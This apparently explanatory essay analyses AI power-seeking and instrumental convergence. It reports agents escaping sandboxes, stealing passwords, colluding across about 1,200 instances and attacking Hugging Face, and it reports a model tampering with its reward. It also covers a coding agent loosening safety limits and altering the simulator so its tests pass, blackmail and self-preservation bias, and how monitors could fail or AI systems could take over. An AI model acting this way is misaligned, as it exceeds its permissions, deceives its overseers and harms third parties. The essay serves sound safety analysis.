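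In simulated tests, the model, nicknamed Hacker-Opus, broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked other computer systems to get an answer key. It would also tamper with its own reward function. This looks like instrumental reasoning, since all of these actions could bring more reward.

But Tangermann also reports that the model helped with weapons when asked, which would not obviously bring it any reward. So training on loopholes seems to have taught the model to pursue reward and also made it less restrained in general. Anthropic built the model to be bad, so we can't infer much from its behaviour about how often ordinary training produces one like it.

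### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models broke into real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, the AI-hosting company. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to find and use a weakness in software to obtain a hidden answer. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways around both restrictions and began to share discoveries and divide up the work. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

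The Decoder reports that a review by the evaluation group METR two months earlier had documented 44 incidents in which AI agents at leading companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

OpenAI traces the behaviour to several causes. The agents had learned to cheat, and cheating had become more common and earned rewards during training of the main model involved. They also rarely gave up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. The company thinks the agents' habit of contacting each other grew out of training that allowed some agents to work as a team.

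Most of the agents had already got the correct answer by cheating. They kept attacking because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it. The program did not check this, and days of attacks earned them no extra points.

This bears on the dispute about bounded goals. Each agent had a limited task, with an answer it could find and submit. Like Bostrom's agent with its 32 paperclips, these agents weren't sure they had succeeded, so they kept acquiring access to make sure. Their training hadn't penalised effort, or harm to others, enough to stop them.

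Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the attack. In *The OpenAI Hack Was a Mini Paperclip Maximizer* (2026), the security writer Daniel Miessler called it a real instance of the paperclip maximiser, because the agents pursued their assigned goal in a way that nobody wanted or foresaw. In *The OpenAI “rogue AI” that wasn’t*, the blogger ndurner calls the agents "means-misaligned", because they used forbidden methods but had no goal beyond completing their task. As far as anyone knew, they had spent days at large looking only for test answers. The post also cites Herbie Bradley's view that a case of cheating for reward doesn't imply the much more dangerous properties of instrumental convergence.

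Ann Dooms, a mathematician at the Belgian university VUB, thinks people in this debate attribute too much to the machines. She points to serious technical mistakes, including the weaknesses in OpenAI's supposedly isolated environment, and says the company needs a better reward function. In her view, talk of cunning agents protects OpenAI from criticism and even earns it admiration.

Dooms is right that better engineering could have prevented the attack. OpenAI found that the model's tendency to break into systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But while a poor reward function explains why the agents tried to pass the test by any means, it takes the usefulness of passwords and access to explain why they went after those in particular.

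The distinction between means and ends matters less for instrumental convergence than it seems to, because Bostrom's thesis is about means. An agent that wanted only test answers would be a good example of it. Some of these agents went further and stopped thinking about their own tasks, instead collecting access and information that might be useful to the group. This is close to acquiring resources in Bostrom's sense.

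The attack isn't evidence of convergence between agents with different goals, because these agents were all trying to pass the same test. Some of them refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Access was as useful to the agents that refused as to the others, so its usefulness alone didn't determine what an agent did.

### Four causes that can look alike

An agent that takes a password it has no right to might do so for any of four reasons. It may have worked out that the password will help with its task. It may be imitating what a person or a fictional machine would do. Training may have rewarded similar actions so often that they have become a habit. Or, after hundreds of steps, it may have lost track of its instructions. Researchers can tell these apart by changing one thing at a time:

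| Possible cause | What to change | Expected result if it is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Make the action useless, and make this obvious to the agent | It stops |
| Imitation of human text | Tell a different story with the same incentives | Its behaviour changes with the story |
| Habit rewarded in training | Train two copies of a model, and reward such actions in only one | Only that copy takes them, even when they don't help |
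| Loss of track | Restate the goal and remove the record of earlier steps | It goes back to following its instructions |

Persisting with a useless action is evidence of habit only if the agent knows the action is useless. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gained nothing by carrying on, but they expected to, so an observer who looked only at the scores might have mistaken their reasoning for habit.

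By these tests, the office shortcuts point towards instrumental reasoning, since they nearly vanished when they stopped being useful and hardly changed with the stakes. The failures in Pihlakas and Kuriakose's tasks look more like the models losing track of what they were doing. The blackmail is harder to classify. Lynch and colleagues could test the same incentives without the affair and the looming deadline, or train a model on text without stories about machines that rebel.

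Asking models about their motives is unlikely to settle the matter, because developers can train them to give reassuring answers. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes looking for inconsistent decisions instead. Suppose a model advises a company on whether to replace an old system with a slightly better one. If it recommends the change when told it is the new system, but opposes it on the same evidence when told it is the old one, its advice is biased towards itself. That bias could come from imitation as easily as from reasoning.

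Habit and reasoning are the hardest explanations to separate, because training can reward reasoning itself. A model that has earned thousands of rewards by finding passwords may look for them out of habit, or because it has learned to work out what would help. Researchers could put it in a new setting where passwords are easy to find but plainly useless, and where some unfamiliar kind of access would solve the task. A model acting from habit should still look for passwords, while one that reasons about means should ignore them and look for whatever works. If models with quite different tasks all found the new kind of access and took it against instructions, that would be much stronger evidence for instrumental convergence than any of these experiments has produced.

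## What does each picture imply for the risk from advanced AI?

An agent that understands how useful money or access would be may still leave them alone. In *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith admits that he left this too vague in earlier work, when he used instrumental convergence to explain why AI systems might turn on people. He now gives three conditions that a system must meet before it seeks power in the way people fear:

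- Agency: it acts on plans, understands the world well enough to see how power would help, considers plans that people would forbid, and sticks to the plan it chooses.
- Motivation: it cares at least a little about results in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it.
- Incentives: given everything it wants and everything it could do, seeking power is its best option.

A system with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not meet the motivation condition, because even if extra computers might help it, it has no time to break into them. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build systems that plan over unlimited periods, though he thinks a system could come to care about the distant future by accident, for example if it learned to prevent harm no matter how far off. He still expects advanced systems to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or come close,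 because companies want AI that can carry out a week-long project or run a business. He is much less sure about the incentives condition.

### What the agent has to weigh

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her decision depends on how happy she is with her job and salary, how much she wants money she would have to spend in hiding under a new name, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught.

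We can write the same choice for an AI system. Let S be the value of its best peaceful option, W the value of succeeding in a bid for power, and F the value of failing. Let c be how much it dislikes the means, and p its chance of success. Seeking power is its better option if:

pW + (1 − p)F − c > S

As Tarsney showed, an agent that already expects to do well needs better odds before it will gamble. Suppose success is worth 1, and compare a satisfied agent, whose peaceful option is worth 0.9, with a dissatisfied one, whose peaceful option is worth 0.2. Fear of failure and dislike of the means change the chance of success that each must exceed:

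| | Chance needed if the peaceful option is worth 0.9 | Chance needed if it is worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Failure is worth 0, no dislike of the means | 90% | 20% |
| Failure is worth −1, no dislike of the means | 95% | 60% |
| Failure is worth 0, dislike of the means is 0.15 | It never tries | 35% |

Making failure worse has a large effect on the dissatisfied agent but little on the satisfied one, which already had a lot to lose. Mild moral reluctance is enough to stop the satisfied agent, because it had only 0.1 to gain.

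Strong rivals and good security lower the chance of success. If they reduce it from 95 to 50 per cent, the satisfied agent gives up, but the dissatisfied one still tries unless failure is bad enough. Carlsmith distinguishes "option control", which changes what an AI system can do, from "motivation control", which changes what it wants. Societies use both against crime by making it hard to get away with and by teaching children that it is wrong. He thinks AI researchers focus too much on the extremes, such as a system people could trust with any amount of power or a prison that would hold a system regardless of what it wanted.

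### Three kinds of system

An open-ended maximiser with a long time horizon meets the first two conditions, and obeying may be worth almost nothing to it compared with taking control. Suppose the paperclip machine expects to make a million paperclips if it obeys, a million billion if it takes control, and none if it tries and fails. Trying to take control would then yield more paperclips on average than obeying if the chance of success were above one in a billion.

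But a weak maximiser's peaceful options include waiting. If its chance of seizing power would be one in a thousand today and one in two next year, it does better to obey for now, provided nobody is likely to replace it in the meantime. Its good behaviour while weak is therefore poor evidence of what it will do when it is stronger.

A system with bounded goals is like the satisfied agent as long as it can meet its targets peacefully, but it becomes more like the dissatisfied one when a target is out of reach or people threaten to undo its work. A system that manages an electricity supply might have no reason to seek more control in an ordinary week but a strong reason to do so during a shortage. Designers can reduce this danger by choosing targets that the system can meet with the means they have given it.

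Competition and human selection influence a system's goals, so they can produce either kind. Developers who keep whichever systems finish the most tasks may unintentionally select for ones that are willing to break rules. Selection can also favour a system that is hard to remove, even if it never plans for its own survival. Carlsmith's conditions would not cover such a system, because they describe deliberate power-seeking.

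| | Open-ended maximiser | Bounded goals | Shaped by competition or human selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers power-seeking | A good enough chance of success, with nothing to gain by waiting | A target it can't meet or expects to lose | Whatever its selectors rewarded, knowingly or not |
| How far it goes | As far as more power still helps | Until the target seems secure | As far as the selected behaviour takes it |
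| Response to shutdown | Resists when resisting pays | Accepts it if the target will hold without it | Depends on whether developers kept or discarded systems that resisted |
| What reduces the risk | Rivals, monitoring, other values that limit the goal | Narrow tasks, wide target ranges, deadlines | Human control of copying, tests for hidden faults |

### When success becomes almost certain

An agent that is sure to succeed will seek power whether its peaceful option is worth 0.9 or 0.999, because it no longer risks failure. Scruples about the means may not restrain it much either, because an agent with many routes to power can look for one that it doesn't mind taking.

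Carlsmith thinks much of the classic writing on AI risk assumes an agent with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead great enough for complete world domination. In that case only a very weak form of instrumental convergence is needed, because the agent just has to see some benefit in having taken over. This partly answers the complaint in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that nobody has established a strong form of the thesis, but it doesn't cover an agent that objects to the result. Someone who would hate to rule the world prefers an ordinary life, so even certain success wouldn't tempt them.

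Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that the first superintelligence would have such an advantage if AI improved extremely fast. He doesn't think it inevitable, because slightly weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could have used them to strengthen computer security and monitor the superintelligence. Rival companies would probably have powerful systems too.

This defence can fail because it relies on those other systems. A monitor might approve behaviour it has identified as dangerous, or several systems might each stop obeying people without having agreed to do so. Suppose a takeover needs three systems, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to join. The chance that all three are willing is one in a thousand if their motives are independent, but one in ten if they are copies that always share the same motives. Carlsmith expects copies to have highly correlated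 motives, and thinks some correlation may persist between models that different companies trained by similar methods.

He uses "global vulnerability" to mean any situation in which people keep control only because AI systems choose not to seek power, or because people actively restrict what those systems can do. He thinks the world is on course for this even if no single system ever gains a decisive advantage.

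### How much would developers have to specify?

Developers might try to avoid the danger by giving a system a better objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information about human preferences that would take. A consequentialist objective depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Their example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. It is scored on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. Its score improves while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

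Marklund and colleagues model an agent that knows exactly how the world works and maximises an imperfect version of what the designer wants. They call its performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between two baselines. The higher baseline is an agent that knows nothing, which can do little harm, so the grid carries on much as before. The lower is a fully informed agent that maximises a randomly chosen objective, which they expect would produce something worth almost nothing to people. This definition covers more than disempowerment, and a catastrophe in this sense needn't involve seeking power.

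Their main theorem has the form:

Information needed ≥ D / a

Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about, and a is the highest of these chances. D measures how hard it is to pick out a safe outcome, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the objective must specify about a million safe outcomes before the agent can expect to reach one.

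Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe objective might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. Their theorem requires less information than this. In their simplest case, if one outcome in a thousand is safe and the designer wants a 90 per cent chance of a safe result, D is about 8.5 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being possible, the objective needs at least 8.5 billion bits, or about one gigabyte. That is a lot of human feedback, but not an astronomical amount. The theorem would require terabytes for each outcome only if safe outcomes were almost unimaginably rare.

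The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value. They argue that this hardly helps, but they assume that if one outcome in a group is impossible, all the others are too. That is hard to accept for broad groups. A year can pass without a major blackout in countless ways, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them.

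The result undermines the hope that bounding a goal is enough to make it safe. A bounded goal needs to measure the right thing as much as an open-ended one does. For example, an objective of no more than five outages a year still scores outcomes, and an agent could meet it by loosening the safety limits.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that restraint can help, a result they call Goldilocks' Law. An objective that contains any information about human preferences, however little, can be designed so that an agent pursuing it does better than an ignorant agent, as long as its choices stay close enough to the ignorant agent's. This requires that choices that look equally good to an ignorant agent sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The result resembles quantilising, which also keeps an agent near a set of ordinary actions. The proof doesn't determine how much restraint is right for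 a real system, and too much would make the system useless. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps learning what people want might do better than one with a fixed objective.

### Bids for power that make no sense

An agent could also seek power when it has no good reason to. *Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that language models may come to seek power for its own sake, either through the character they take on or through reinforcement learning. Taylor adds that a model can be excellent at tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, and still be bad at judging whether an action serves a larger plan. Such a model might carry out dangerous steps in a plan that could never work.

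The calculation about incentives can fail for such an agent. Suppose its peaceful option is worth 0.9, and it believes that seeking power has a 99 per cent chance of success when the real chance is 1 per cent. It will seek power, and the threat of punishment will barely deter it because it doesn't expect to fail. People would probably stop it in the end, but it could do a lot of damage first. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from well-judged power-seeking, and recommends more effort on limiting what models are able to do.

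There is already some evidence of bad judgement. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The UK AI Security Institute then reported another, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed failures in operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. This supports Taylor's point about judgement, but a model that breaks into a system to finish a task isn't seeking power for its own sake.

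### Harm from ordinary systems in competition

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. In *Video and transcript of talk on giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith sets aside gradual disempowerment to focus on something like a violent robot rebellion. His three conditions are designed for that kind of event, and they are little help in anticipating a gradual loss of control.

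Suppose ten companies must each decide whether to hand their main decisions to AI. Handing them over earns a company 3, but it costs each of the ten companies 0.5, because people become less able to understand and correct the economy. Each company gains 2.5 by going ahead, whatever the others do. If all ten go ahead, each ends up 2 worse off than if none had.

Every system in this example could have a modest target, obey its owner and have a working off switch. But a company that switched its system off would lose 2.5 while its competitors carried on. Hendrycks's military leaders, who fear losing a war if they keep control of their weapons, face a similar choice. Changing the goals of any one system wouldn't solve the problem. Before they became too dependent on AI to turn back, the companies would need a law or an agreement that applied to all of them.

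### Why the risk may be low for now

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low for the models the company had by 15 July. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) had called the risk from the company's models "very low, but not fully negligible".

*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post on the 2026 report, outlines Anthropic's argument. The company considers eight routes to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, hidden weaknesses in code that would help later models, and a model copying itself to outside computers. Its central claim is that a model probably couldn't undermine Anthropic's oversight without leaving signs. It also argues that current models aren't capable enough to correctly do everything a catastrophic plan would require.

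In a review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it wasn't an independent test of the models.

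Anthropic's low estimate could quickly become outdated because it depends partly on its models' limited capabilities. Suppose a catastrophic plan has ten steps, and a model must get every one right without a second chance. A model that succeeds at each step half the time would complete the plan about once in a thousand attempts. With an 80 per cent success rate at each step, it would complete the plan in about 11 per cent of attempts, and with a 95 per cent rate, in about 60 per cent. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

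Capabilities may also grow faster as AI does more of the research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

While AI systems are too weak to take power, those that judge their chances well are unlikely to try, whether they resemble the paperclip machine or the thermostat. In the earlier example, neither the satisfied agent nor the dissatisfied one would try with a 5 per cent chance of success, and only the dissatisfied one would try with a 50 per cent chance. The difference between the two pictures therefore matters most when AI systems have a real chance of success but success is far from certain. If success becomes almost certain, a nearly satisfied agent may try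 too, unless it objects to taking power.

Good behaviour by today's models gives limited evidence about that later period. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), Carlsmith uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI system really could succeed in going against people. He proposes first making sure that a system follows instructions in safe situations, but it must then behave just as well in dangerous ones. Developers can't test this directly, because a failed test could be the catastrophe they were trying to prevent.
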